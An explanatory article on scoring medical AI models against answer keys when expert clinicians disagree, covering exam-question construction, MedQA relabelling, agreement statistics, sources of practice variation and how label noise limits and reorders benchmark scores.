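# Evaluating medical AI when expert clinicians disagree about the right answer

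## How a medical answer key is made

Clinical decision support software helps clinicians or patients work out what is wrong and what to do about it. Much of it now runs on large language models, which take a description of a patient in ordinary prose and return a diagnosis or a plan. Developers test such a model on a benchmark, a fixed collection of cases, each with an answer that counts as correct. That answer is the case's reference label, which researchers often call the ground truth or the gold standard. The answer key is the full set of labels and the rule for scoring against them.

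People write answer keys, and competent people disagree on many clinical questions. A model whose answer differs from the key may be wrong, or it may have given the answer that a different group of good doctors would have put in the key. The score is the same in both cases. How often the second case occurs depends heavily on where the cases came from and who labelled them.

### One case, from vignette to score

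Several of the best-known benchmarks take their questions from medical exams. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) develops questions for the US licensing exam and publishes a handbook for exam writers. This handbook, the *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021), gives a sample vignette, a short description of a patient. A 32-year-old man has had four days of worsening weakness in his arms and legs. He had a respiratory infection ten days ago. He is breathing fast and shallowly, both sides of his face are weak, he can feel touch normally, and he has no tendon reflexes. The candidate must choose the most likely diagnosis from five options: acute disseminated encephalomyelitis, Guillain-Barré syndrome, myasthenia gravis, poliomyelitis or polymyositis. The keyed answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, often after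 an infection.

More than 400 medical school teachers, physicians and other health professionals sit on the board's committees, according to NBME (2026), and each writes questions in their own field. The committee then reviews every question, sometimes over several rounds, before approving it. Approved questions first appear unscored on real exams so that statisticians can see how candidates respond. Committees later review the questions in use to check that the medicine is still current, and eventually retire them, as NBME's *Journey of an Item* (2026) describes. The letter B beside the case is one writer's proposed answer, which a committee approved and candidates' responses gave no reason to reject.

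To score a language model on such a case, a program sends it the vignette and the options, extracts the letter from its reply and compares that letter with the key. Accuracy is the share of letters that match. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models this way in September 2026. One of their benchmarks was MedQA, whose test set holds 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The models' accuracy on it ranged from 67.5% to 94.7%.

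They also ran a harder version in which they withheld the options from MedQA and two similar benchmarks and let each model answer in free text. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, as an LLM judge to check whether each reply meant the same as the keyed answer. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%.

### Rules that make one answer best

The Guillain-Barré question uses the single-best-answer format, in which exactly one option earns credit, though others may be partly right. Billings and colleagues write that experts would all agree on Guillain-Barré syndrome as the best answer, and would also agree that the other four diagnoses are somewhat likely. The question is fair because all five options can be ranked on a single scale of likelihood, with poliomyelitis the least likely.

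The handbook also prints a flawed question as a warning. Test takers must choose the true statement about pseudogout, a joint disease, from five options. These concern heredity, pain, an X-ray finding, women and a drug. There is no best answer because the options can't be ranked on a common scale. Nobody can say whether the claim about women is truer than the claim about pain, so test takers have to guess what the writer had in mind.

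A second rule is that someone who knows the medicine should usually be able to produce the keyed answer from the vignette and the question alone, with the options covered. The NBME has also stopped using formats in which candidates mark every true statement. Those formats require a decision about how true a statement must be to count as true, and reviewers who looked at such questions later often changed the key.

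Candidates' responses then reveal many of the errors the committee missed. Statisticians look at the percentage who chose the keyed option and at the discrimination index, the correlation between getting the question right and doing well on the whole exam. Billings and colleagues give an example in which 2% of candidates chose the keyed option, 76% chose another, and the discrimination index was −0.21. The key is almost certainly wrong. In another example, 31% chose the keyed option and 43% chose a rival, and the strongest quarter of candidates split 40% to 43%. This pattern is typical of a question with two right answers, and the handbook's instruction is not to score it until a content expert has reviewed it. Nananukul and Kejriwal applied the idea to models. Among the questions that all twelve of their main models missed, they flagged for inspection those on which at least eight chose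 the same unkeyed answer.

The 31-point drop in the free-text test seems odd given the cover-the-options rule. If every question could be answered without seeing the options, as the rule requires, a model that knew the medicine should have lost little accuracy. Models may recognise answers better than they recall them, or the questions may break the rule, particularly those about treatment or the next test to order. "Best" in this format means best of the options listed, so without the list, a sensible drug that the question writer didn't think to include is marked wrong. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and both probably contribute.

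All these rules suit an exam. A question with a disputed answer punishes good candidates at random, so examiners throw it out. *Script Concordance Tests*, a 2008 guide to a different kind of exam, notes that a multiple-choice question is conventionally considered poor if it splits a reference panel. Question writers may also simplify the patient. The NBME advises them in its handbook not to follow real cases too closely, because these "often have atypical features", and to make patients in vignettes tell the truth about themselves. An emergency department, however, must treat the man who has two diseases and gives an unreliable account of his drinking. So a benchmark assembled from exam questions contains, by design, few of the cases that divide doctors, and high scores on it are evidence about the cases on which doctors already agree.

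### What happened when doctors relabelled MedQA

MedQA carries over each question, its options and the letter marked correct, but none of the statistics on exam candidates' answers that would expose a bad key. A Google team building Med-Gemini, a family of medical models, checked the whole test set by recruiting 18 US primary care physicians and having at least three of them answer each question (Saab, Tu and colleagues, *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, 2024).

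The physicians first saw the question and its four options without the key. They chose every option they thought appropriate, which could be several or none, and reported whether the question referred to something absent, such as a figure or a lab result, and whether having it might change their answer. They then saw the keyed answer and could revise their own. This order matters because a doctor who has already seen the key will find it easier to believe that the question contained enough information to reach it.

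A physician's rating counted as a label error if the final answer still left out the keyed option, and as ambiguous if that answer included more than one option. To judge each question, Saab and colleagues drew three ratings at random, with replacement, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. When all three ratings had to agree, 3.8% of questions lacked necessary information, 2.9% had a label error and 0.7% were ambiguous, making 7.4% of the test set unfit for use.

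These percentages are averages over simulated committees, not counts of questions that every physician objected to. Because committee members are drawn with replacement, two objectors among three physicians still produce a unanimous committee in 8 of every 27 draws. The voting rule matters more. When a majority was enough to remove a question, the filter removed up to 20.9% of questions. Med-Gemini's accuracy rose from 91.1% to 91.8% under the unanimity rule and to 92.9% under the majority rule.

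The average overlap between two physicians' answers was only about 50% before they saw the key, and about 75% afterwards. Some of that rise must come from doctors recognising an answer they had forgotten, since they were generalists answering questions from every specialty, in about four minutes each, with no instruction to look anything up. Some of it may come from deference to a printed answer. Either way, the 2.9% includes only objections that physicians still held after seeing the key.

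Other checks have found similar faults on a smaller scale. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, found a MedQA question about an electrocardiogram that was not included. Medical students cleaning data for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) found a question in another benchmark, MedExQA, whose key named the wrong cranial nerve for chewing. Both faults can be fixed without settling a clinical disagreement. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports cases that are harder to resolve. Without seeing the key, clinicians worked through 319 MedQA questions, most of them chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong. Where both clinicians disagreed with the key, *FindTheFlaws* leaves three explanations open: the clinicians erred, the key was wrong, or the clinicians had trained in British practice and the question assumed American practice, which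 would mean there was no error to correct.

### Measuring agreement

Raw percentages overstate agreement, since two people who label cases at random will sometimes coincide. The usual correction is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each sort the same 100 patients into urgent and not urgent. Each calls 20 patients urgent, and they give the same answer for 80 of the 100.

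| | Doctor B: urgent | Doctor B: not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: urgent | 10 | 10 |
| Doctor A: not urgent | 10 | 70 |

Observed agreement is 0.80, but much of that could arise by chance. If both doctors assigned labels at random, at their usual rates, they would both say "urgent" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of cases and both say "not urgent" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, for a total chance agreement of 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. It is so low because, as the table shows, Doctor B agreed about only half of the 20 patients whom Doctor A thought urgent.

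Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If each doctor had called 50 patients urgent, the same 80 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.6. This makes it hard to compare kappas from different groups of patients.

Three related measures of agreement are common in this literature. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and can count a small disagreement on an ordered scale as less serious than a large one. The intraclass correlation is used for numerical scores and gives the share of their variation that comes from real differences between cases rather than from the raters.

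### Three kinds of key in one study

A comparison published in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026 is a good sample of current practice because it used three different answer keys on the same systems. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health compared two products sold to clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The general models did better on all three keys, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist*, a news report by Spichak (2026) in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*.

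The first key was MedQA's list of answer letters. Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. Gemini's score is higher than the share of MedQA questions that Saab and colleagues' physicians had judged fit for use, which is a reason for caution about the last few points. The second key was HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with written grading criteria, which a panel of language models applied. GPT led with 88.0%, and the two clinical products scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

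Peer reviewers objected that the general models had probably been trained on these public questions and their answers. The team responded with a third test, which used 100 real queries from physicians. These queries had no existing answer key, so the opinions of physician raters served as the key. Three raters from a panel of twelve scored each response for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it.

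In *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth*, an essay on the study, the emergency physician John Lee (2026) reports that the raters' four-point scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10 to 0.20, which is barely above chance. Agreement became respectable only when the scores were reduced to two values, acceptable and unacceptable. A low alpha can mean that doctors hold different standards, or that the answers were so close in quality that the scores reflected little except taste. In either case, most readers took a ranking from the study, but the raters were far better at telling passable answers from bad ones than at ranking the passable ones.

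Both companies attacked the study. OpenEvidence alleged contaminated benchmarks and an undisclosed conflict of interest, and called for a retraction. Oermann stood by the results and the disclosures. UpToDate's complaint, that the study lacked "a rigorous clinical reference standard", bears more directly on answer keys. The complaint is true, but UpToDate did not say what such a standard would be for an open question from a working physician, and it is not obvious that one exists. Spichak also reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, objected that overall impressions favour general models because they write more fluently.

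### Closed questions and open ones

Whether a single reference label is enough depends on the task. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Single-Reference Benchmarks for Clinical Reasoning*, would keep it for closed tasks with a stable answer, such as recalling facts, recognising what a guideline recommends, staging a cancer (assigning it to a category by how far it has spread) and narrow diagnosis. For open management decisions that depend on uncertain evidence or on what the patient wants, they argue that agreement with one reference answer is not enough by itself.

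Questions in the same format can be closed, with one right answer, or open, with more than one. NBME writers can attach a question about diagnosis and a question about management to the same vignette. "What does the man with no reflexes have?" is closed. "How should his doctors treat him?" is partly open, since neurologists regard immunoglobulin infusions and plasma exchange as about equally effective for Guillain-Barré syndrome. If the question listed both treatments and the key credited only one, it would not be testing medical knowledge. Saab and colleagues found this problem in MedQA, where most questions ask for the "best" or "most appropriate" option and it is often unclear that only one qualifies.

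Zhou and colleagues give the example of a 63-year-old man with lung cancer that has spread to a single group of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest. The vignette gives his cancer's stage and mutation, his fitness and his lung function, and surgeons could probably remove the tumour. One team might give drug treatment and then operate, while another might choose chemotherapy and radiation together, with no operation. More facts about the tumour would not settle the choice, because the teams weigh the evidence, the side effects and the patient's goals differently. Zhou and colleagues still consider some answers wrong. They write that a response that listed several drugs for his mutation as interchangeable would fail on the evidence, even if one of those drugs matched the key.

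## Why competent clinicians choose differently

The two teams in the lung cancer example could work in the same hospital. Doctors' choices also differ from town to town, and researchers measured those differences long before anyone tested software on clinical cases. In the 1930s J. Alison Glover noticed that tonsillectomy rates varied greatly between school districts in England and Wales, as *Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* recounts. In 1973 John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn published the best-known study of such differences, an analysis of medical care in Vermont, in *Science*.

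Wennberg, a doctor trained in epidemiology, had the job of planning Vermont's health services. According to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, a history of the project that grew out of his work there, he and Gittelsohn grouped the state's towns into 13 areas by the hospital residents used most. They then combined hospital discharge records, surveys of hospitals and claims to Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. This let them compare whole populations instead of one doctor's patients. *Regional and gender variations in appendicectomy*, a German study of operation rates, reports that the areas differed widely in medical resources, use of services and hospital spending.

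Practice variation means differences in treatment that patients' conditions do not explain. Some of it arises in preference-sensitive decisions, where the choice between defensible options depends on how someone weighs the benefits and risks. For example, many women with early breast cancer can have either the lump or the whole breast removed, with similar survival. The patient's values should settle such a choice, but often the doctor's do. *Between Scylla and Charybdis?* reports that where the evidence for a treatment is weak, variation follows physicians' preferences rather than patients'. An answer key written by doctors from one region may therefore contain some of that region's habits.

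### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Researchers can learn little about individual doctors from differences between regions. To study individual doctors, they often use a scheme from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, that divides unwanted variability in professional judgment into three parts.

Suppose two emergency doctors assess the same 100 patients with chest pain and decide which ones to admit. If one admits 40 and the other 25, the difference in their admission rates is level noise. If both admit 30, but one worries more about frail patients and the other about those with a family history of heart disease, they will still disagree about many individuals, which is pattern noise. If one of them rereads a file a month later and reverses the decision, the change is occasion noise.

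When researchers measure each part as a standard deviation, the squares add up:

total noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

If doctors scored urgency on a 100-point scale with level noise of 3 points, stable pattern noise of 6 and occasion noise of 2, total noise would be the square root of 9 + 36 + 4, or 7 points. Correcting for every doctor's general strictness or leniency would remove all the level noise but reduce the total only to 6.3. Pattern noise seems to be common in medicine. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a review that documented it in 7 of 14 studies of medical decisions.

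The scheme classifies disagreement by its pattern but does not identify the causes. A doctor's consistent pattern of choices may come from a sound reading of weak evidence, from knowing what patients want, or from a bad habit learned in training.

### Thin evidence

Molecular tumour boards are a good place to study the effect of weak evidence. These committees of specialists read the genetic profile of a patient's cancer and recommend a drug that matches it. Large trials support the match for some mutations, but for others there may be only laboratory work or a few case reports.

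In *A prospective study comparing highly qualified Molecular Tumor Boards with AI-powered software* (Bando, Naito and colleagues, 2024), molecular tumor boards at 12 leading Japanese hospitals independently assessed the same 50 simulated cases. Physicians from those boards had jointly written a consensus recommendation for each case, which served as the reference label. The boards' average agreement with the consensus was 62%, and individual boards ranged from 48% to 86%. Agreement was 88–100% where the evidence was strong and 18–30% where it was weak.

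The American TAPUR study, which treats patients with advanced cancer using drugs matched to their tumours' mutations, ran a similar check on real cases. A second board reviewed 107 of them without seeing the first board's advice. Zhou and colleagues report that the two boards agreed fully or partly in 79% of cases. When they disagreed, the most common reason was the strength of the evidence that the drug would work. The TAPUR boards had an easier task than the Japanese ones because they were judging a match that the patient's own doctors had already proposed, and the 79% includes partial agreement.

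In a third comparison, two boards reviewed the same 41 tumour profiles, and their lists of treatments overlapped by 66% on average. *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data* reports more overlap where the evidence came from patients than where it came from the laboratory. The Japanese gap is too large to blame easily on careless doctors, because the same boards agreed nearly always about well-studied mutations but less than a third of the time about poorly studied ones. Some of the gap may have another cause, such as a wider choice of experimental drugs for the poorly studied mutations.

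### Risk and values in one lung cancer case

The 63-year-old man in Zhou and colleagues' case has stage IIIA lung cancer. His affected lymph nodes aren't bulky, there is no distant spread, and he is fit enough for an operation. The tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene, for which targeted drugs exist, and no PD-L1, a protein doctors measure when considering immunotherapy.

Under the plan that includes surgery, if the surgeons remove all the cancer, the man can then take osimertinib, a drug that targets his mutation and has lengthened survival in patients whose cancer was completely removed. If he has chemotherapy and radiation instead, he can take osimertinib afterwards, provided the cancer has not progressed. In patients with inoperable stage III disease, taking osimertinib after chemotherapy and radiation greatly lengthened the time before the cancer grew again.

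Clinicians can cite a good trial for either plan, but the trials do not show which plan is better. One enrolled people whose tumours surgeons had completely removed, and the other enrolled people whose tumours surgeons could not remove. Their main outcomes also differed: survival in one and time to progression in the other. This man does not yet belong to either group, because nobody knows before the operation whether surgeons will be able to remove the whole tumour.

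Tolerance for risk also influences the choice. Surgery carries much of its danger at the start, in exchange for a chance of removing the disease. A surgeon with good recent results may favor it, while an oncologist who has just seen a similar patient fail to recover from an operation may not. Patients also differ in how they view side effects, time in hospital and living with uncertainty, so two men with identical scans could hear the same explanation and choose differently without either making a mistake.

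Few studies measure how often patients' wishes change a treatment. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) gives a rough idea. It compared a South Korean cancer team's decisions with those of an early IBM program, and the two differed for 38 patients with stomach cancer. Three of those patients wanted to join a clinical trial, and three refused a drug that their insurance would not pay for.

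### Categories with vague edges

Clinicians can also disagree because diagnostic categories have no sharp boundaries. Pathologists sort breast biopsies into benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, cancerous cells still confined to the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. The tissue's appearance under the microscope changes gradually from one category to the next. Yet a woman with DCIS may have surgery and radiation, while a woman with atypia may only need closer monitoring.

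In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues drew 240 biopsies from registries in New Hampshire and Vermont. They asked 115 pathologists in eight US states to read 60 each, as they would in their own practice, with one slide per biopsy and no shared definitions. Three internationally known experts had already read every slide separately and then met to agree on a reference label for each. Of the 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the reference label.

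| Reference label | Readings that matched | Read as less serious | Read as more serious | Experts' own first readings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | – | 13% | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 35% | 17% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – | 97% |

Of the 27 pathologists who read one of the atypia slides, 9 called it benign, 13 called it atypia and 5 called it DCIS. The overall agreement rate of 75.3% applies only to this mix of slides. Atypia made up 30% of the test slides but makes up 4–10% of breast biopsies, so pathologists presumably agree more often in everyday work.

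When the experts read the 240 slides separately, even they disagreed, and all three gave the same diagnosis on only 180. One at first called 1% of the atypia slides benign, and another called 15% benign. This difference is level noise. It could reflect attitudes to risk, since a pathologist who fears missing a cancer may set a lower threshold for calling cells abnormal. It could equally reflect different teachers. The study can't separate these explanations, partly because nobody told the readers whether to consider the treatment that would follow.

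Clinicians can disagree even when numerical cut-offs define the categories. Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a lung tumour carry PD-L1, and two cut-offs, 1% and 50%, divide the estimates into categories. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists scored 199 tumours and all chose the same category for 62% of them. Their estimates differed by 8 percentage points on average, which is enough to change the category when the estimates fall on either side of a cut-off, such as 0% and 8%, but not when they fall between the cut-offs, such as 20% and 28%.

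Psychiatric categories overlap as well. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-5, it tested the new definitions at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, in their usual style, without knowing any previous diagnosis. The interviews were four hours to two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a combined kappa of 0.28 for major depressive disorder in adults, with individual centres ranging from 0.13 to 0.42. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, the category that includes dementia.

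If two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30% of the same patients, a kappa of 0.28 means they agree on roughly 70% of patients, compared with 58% by chance alone. The second clinician would confirm only about half of the first one's depression diagnoses.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* attributes the disagreement to most of these patients having several problems at once. After hearing much the same story, one clinician might record PTSD, depression, an anxiety disorder and an alcohol problem, while another might decide that PTSD accounted for all the symptoms. They would agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three diagnoses. DSM-III had avoided this with a strict hierarchy in which more serious disorders overrode less serious ones. Later editions dropped parts of the hierarchy after research showed that it discarded useful clinical information.

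### Missing information and second readings

The two DSM-5 interviewers may not have heard the same story, because patients remember new things and describe their symptoms differently to different people. The pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study also had less information than usual. In practice, they would have had several slides and could have ordered special stains or asked for a second opinion. Doctors fill in missing information with guesses about the typical patient, and those guesses differ.

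Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5 among doctors grading chatbots' answers. A single fact can also change a treatment decision, as in a case reported by Choi and colleagues. The patient's stomach cancer had responded well to the drug combination FOLFOX but later returned. The hospital team chose FOLFOX again, while the IBM program, which did not take the earlier response into account, recommended two other drugs.

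Pathologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier reading of the same slide. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* reports that pathologists who re-read breast biopsies months after their first diagnosis agreed with themselves on 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS and 53% of atypia. The atypia figure is only slightly higher than the 48% of atypia readings that matched the panel in Elmore and colleagues' study. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different measures, but if each pathologist had a firm personal definition of atypia, they should agree with themselves far more often than with others. Much of the disagreement about atypia therefore looks like occasion noise (variation between one person's readings of the same case) on slides close to a diagnostic boundary.

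Committees are inconsistent too. Bando and colleagues mention that individual Japanese tumour boards gave different recommendations for similar genetic results. A reference label based on a single reading by one doctor, or on a single board meeting, might have been different a month later.

### Drugs, insurance and equipment

Doctors who agree about the evidence and the patient may still choose differently because different treatments are available to them. The history of Watson for Oncology illustrates this. IBM built the program with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and the cases and preferences of the center's specialists shaped its advice. For each patient, it sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". From about 2016, hospitals in Asia compared its advice with their own cancer teams' choices.

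Watson's recommendations matched those of the local tumour board in Bengaluru, India, in 90% of 638 breast cancer cases, HMP Global Learning Network reported. It also reported agreement of 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. These two rates can't average to 90%, so they probably include only Watson's first-choice category. S. P. Somashekhar, who chaired the study's cancer centre, attributed the lower rates to the greater number of treatments and variables in complicated cases. The full study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2018), was a collaboration with industry. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports agreement of 96.4% for lung cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer in other Indian comparisons.

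Choi and colleagues compared Watson's treatment recommendations with the choices of a hospital team in Incheon, South Korea, for 65 patients with stomach cancer. The team chose a treatment that Watson listed as "recommended" for 41.5% of patients, and one listed as either "recommended" or "for consideration" for 87.7%. In half of the 38 cases where the team did not choose a "recommended" treatment, it gave the drug S-1 alone after surgery, while Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiation or a drug combination. S-1 is routine in Korea but little used in the United States. Another 11 of the 38 cases involved metastatic tumours with the protein HER2, for which Korea's national insurance did not cover some of the drug combinations that Watson recommended.

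*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports the same kind of comparison for 235 patients with stomach cancer in Qingdao, China. Agreement was 43.0% for "recommended" treatments and 54.5% when "for consideration" treatments were included. The largest cause of disagreement was again S-1, which 55 patients received with oxaliplatin, a combination Watson did not offer. Adding that combination would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9%. Tian and colleagues also attributed disagreement to the cost of targeted drugs, limits on state reimbursement, missing regulatory approvals and a shortage of radiotherapy equipment and skills.

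The gap between India's 90% and South Korea's 41.5% may not reflect a difference between countries, because the cancers were different and the Korean figure counts only first choices. The two stomach cancer studies are easier to compare. Their first-choice figures are almost equal, and they differ only when Watson's second category counts, which may partly reflect different versions of the program. Within China, *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports 73.3% agreement for advanced lung cancer at a Beijing hospital. For breast cancer, the systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reports agreement ranging from 23.2% to 93% across hospitals. Agreement was low in metastatic cases partly because China had not yet approved one class of drugs.

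Bed availability and travel distance also affect clinicians' choices. A doctor in a half-empty hospital can admit a patient whom a colleague in a full one would send home. The lung cancer plan without surgery requires radiation on most weekdays for about six weeks, which is hard for a man who lives three hours from the machine. Exam vignettes usually omit such details, although their writers could easily include them.

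### How much of the variation is error

Much of the disagreement among clinicians is not justified. Health researchers call variation unwarranted when patients' needs and preferences do not explain it (*Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation*). Tonsillectomy is the classic example. A 2015 Australian government report found that rates among children differed 6.5-fold between areas. Children in neighbouring districts under the same health policies are unlikely to differ that much in medical need or in their parents' wishes, and *Sociodemographic associations* concludes that much of the disparity is probably unwarranted. In a passage quoted in *Attributing practice variation by its sources*, Wennberg accuses doctors in some hospital markets of practising in ways with "extremely adverse implications for the cost of care".

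Experience also explains some disagreement. In Elmore and colleagues' study, pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched the panel on 72% of slides, while those who saw 20 or more matched it on 80%. This suggests that some mismatches were mistakes that practice would prevent. But the difference is modest, and Elmore and colleagues concede there is no evidence that the panel's labels predict patient outcomes any better than the participants' labels do.

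If disagreement comes from ignorance or loose definitions, teaching should reduce it, and it does to some extent. In one early study of borderline breast lesions, the pathologists were never unanimous. In another, where the pathologists first learned shared criteria, they were unanimous on 58% of slides, according to *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy*. The studies used different slides and readers, so the teaching can't be credited with the whole difference. Better evidence comes from a Japanese study by Sunami, Naito and colleagues, *A Learning Program for Treatment Recommendations by Molecular Tumor Boards*, which compared boards' recommendations with a central committee's before and after a course on choosing treatments when evidence is weak. Agreement rose from 58.7% to 67.9%, which still left disagreement in about a third of cases. Because the course taught the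 committee's own method, the increase may mean that the boards made better choices or only that they made more similar ones.

Survival would be a stronger test than agreement. Tian and colleagues found that patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the rest. This is weak evidence that the local doctors were often wrong to depart from the advice, because doctors tend to depart from standard treatment when a patient is unusually ill or has already failed to respond. Cancer had spread in 37% of the unmatched patients and 29% of the matched ones. The survival gap persisted after a statistical adjustment for stage, but no such adjustment can capture every reason a doctor had for choosing something else.

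Other answers are wrong by any standard. In 3 of the 663 readings of invasive breast cancer, a pathologist called the tissue benign without atypia. In 21 of the 2,070 readings of benign tissue, a pathologist called it invasive cancer. Nearly all the other pathologists could tell the difference, and whether tissue is cancerous doesn't depend on the patient's values or the hospital's budget.

Even where several choices are defensible, a clinician can make one of them for a mistaken reason. Zhou and colleagues' objection to treating EGFR drugs as interchangeable applies to doctors too. In advanced lung cancer, a doctor may reasonably prescribe gefitinib, an older drug, because it is the one the patient can get, but would be mistaken to prescribe it in the belief that it works as well as the newer aumolertinib. Aumolertinib held the disease back for longer in a trial comparing the two directly.

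## What disagreement does to a model's score

When the doctors who write an answer key disagree, every model's expected score against it is below 100%. The highest expected score depends on how widely the doctors disagree and how many of them labelled each case.

### The ceiling

Suppose a benchmark takes each reference label from one expert, drawn at random from a large pool. In any case, each possible answer has some share of the pool behind it. A model's chance of matching the label equals the share behind the answer it gives, so it does best by always giving the most popular answer. Its highest expected accuracy is therefore:

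ceiling = average over cases of the largest share

A second expert from the same pool usually does worse. The chance that two experts both give a particular answer is that answer's share squared, and adding up the squares gives the chance that they match at all:

expert against expert = average over cases of (share₁² + share₂² + …)

Suppose a test has 100 yes/no cases. On 70 of them, 95% of experts would give the same answer, and on the other 30, only 60% would. If each case is graded against one randomly chosen expert's answer, the highest score a model can expect is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%, which it gets by always giving the majority answer. Two randomly chosen experts would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the first group and 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the second, or about 79% overall.

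A model that always gives the majority answer thus beats the average expert by 5.5 points. It can do this without being better at medicine, because it only has to predict the most popular answer, while each expert sometimes sides with the minority. For a yes/no case in which a share p of experts agree, the model's lead is (2p − 1)(1 − p). That lead peaks at 12.5 points when three experts in four agree, and vanishes when they are unanimous or evenly split. Some of the lead may be useful if minority answers are mostly slips, since the model avoids them. But if those answers come from doctors who weigh the risks differently, the lead only measures how closely the model follows the majority.

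Both figures change if more people label each case, even though the model and the experts stay the same:

| Source of each label | Model that always gives the majority answer | Individual expert |
|---|---|---|
| One random expert | 84.5% | 79.0% |
| Majority vote of three random experts | 88.9% | 81.9% |
| Majority of the whole pool | 100% | 84.5% |

So a score of 84% could be nearly perfect or no better than an ordinary specialist's. The Japanese tumour boards described earlier matched their own consensus in 62% of cases on average. A model that scored 62% on those cases would look like a failure, even though it had done as well as the average board at a leading hospital.

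### Noisy labels and wrong rankings

In some tasks a fact lies behind the opinions, such as whether a lump is cancerous, and the experts' labels are imperfect evidence of it. If a yes/no key is wrong in a fraction e of cases, and its errors have nothing to do with the model's errors, then:

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

The factor (1 − 2e) shrinks every difference between models. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, models that are truly 95% and 85% accurate score 72.5% and 67.5%. The gap falls from ten points to five, and detecting a gap half as wide takes roughly four times as many cases.

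*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) calculates how a classifier that is right 99% of the time would score against raters who make mistakes. The raters missed 20% of the positive cases and raised false alarms on 30% of the negative ones, which gave a kappa between raters of 0.25. The classifier scored 74% against a single rater and 88% against the majority of five. Even when the raters' kappa was 0.82, the classifier scored only 94% against a single rater.

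The formula fails when the key and the model make the same mistakes. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a key that is right in 90% of cases. A perfect model scores 90% against it. A model that is right only 80% of the time can also score 90%, if it repeats every one of the key's errors and adds as many of its own. If that second model made only five errors of its own per hundred cases, it would score 95% with a true accuracy of 85%, and so rank above the perfect model. Something similar could happen to a model trained on the notes of doctors who share the key writers' habits, and no one could tell from the scores.

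Rankings can also go wrong without shared habits, because cases that divide the raters count for so little in the score. In another of Resnick and colleagues' constructed examples, 40% of cases are positive, but only 54% of raters label them positive. One classifier gets 80% of those cases right and its rival gets 50%. Over all cases, the first is right 74% of the time and the rival 64%. Against the majority vote of three raters, however, the first scores 63.1% and the rival 63.3%. The reversal is tiny, and the example had to be contrived to produce it. The more realistic danger seems to be that a ten-point lead disappears, as it did here because the better classifier's advantage lay mostly in the hard cases.

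Their advice depends on whether further evidence can establish the right answer. If a biopsy or later follow-up can do so, evaluators should get that evidence, even if only for a sample of cases. If the answer is a matter of judgment, evaluators should score the model against each rater separately and average the results, because a majority vote hides how many raters disagreed.

### Reporting results by level of agreement

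An overall score combines cases where experts agree and cases where they don't. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) argued that evaluators should report a separate score for each group.

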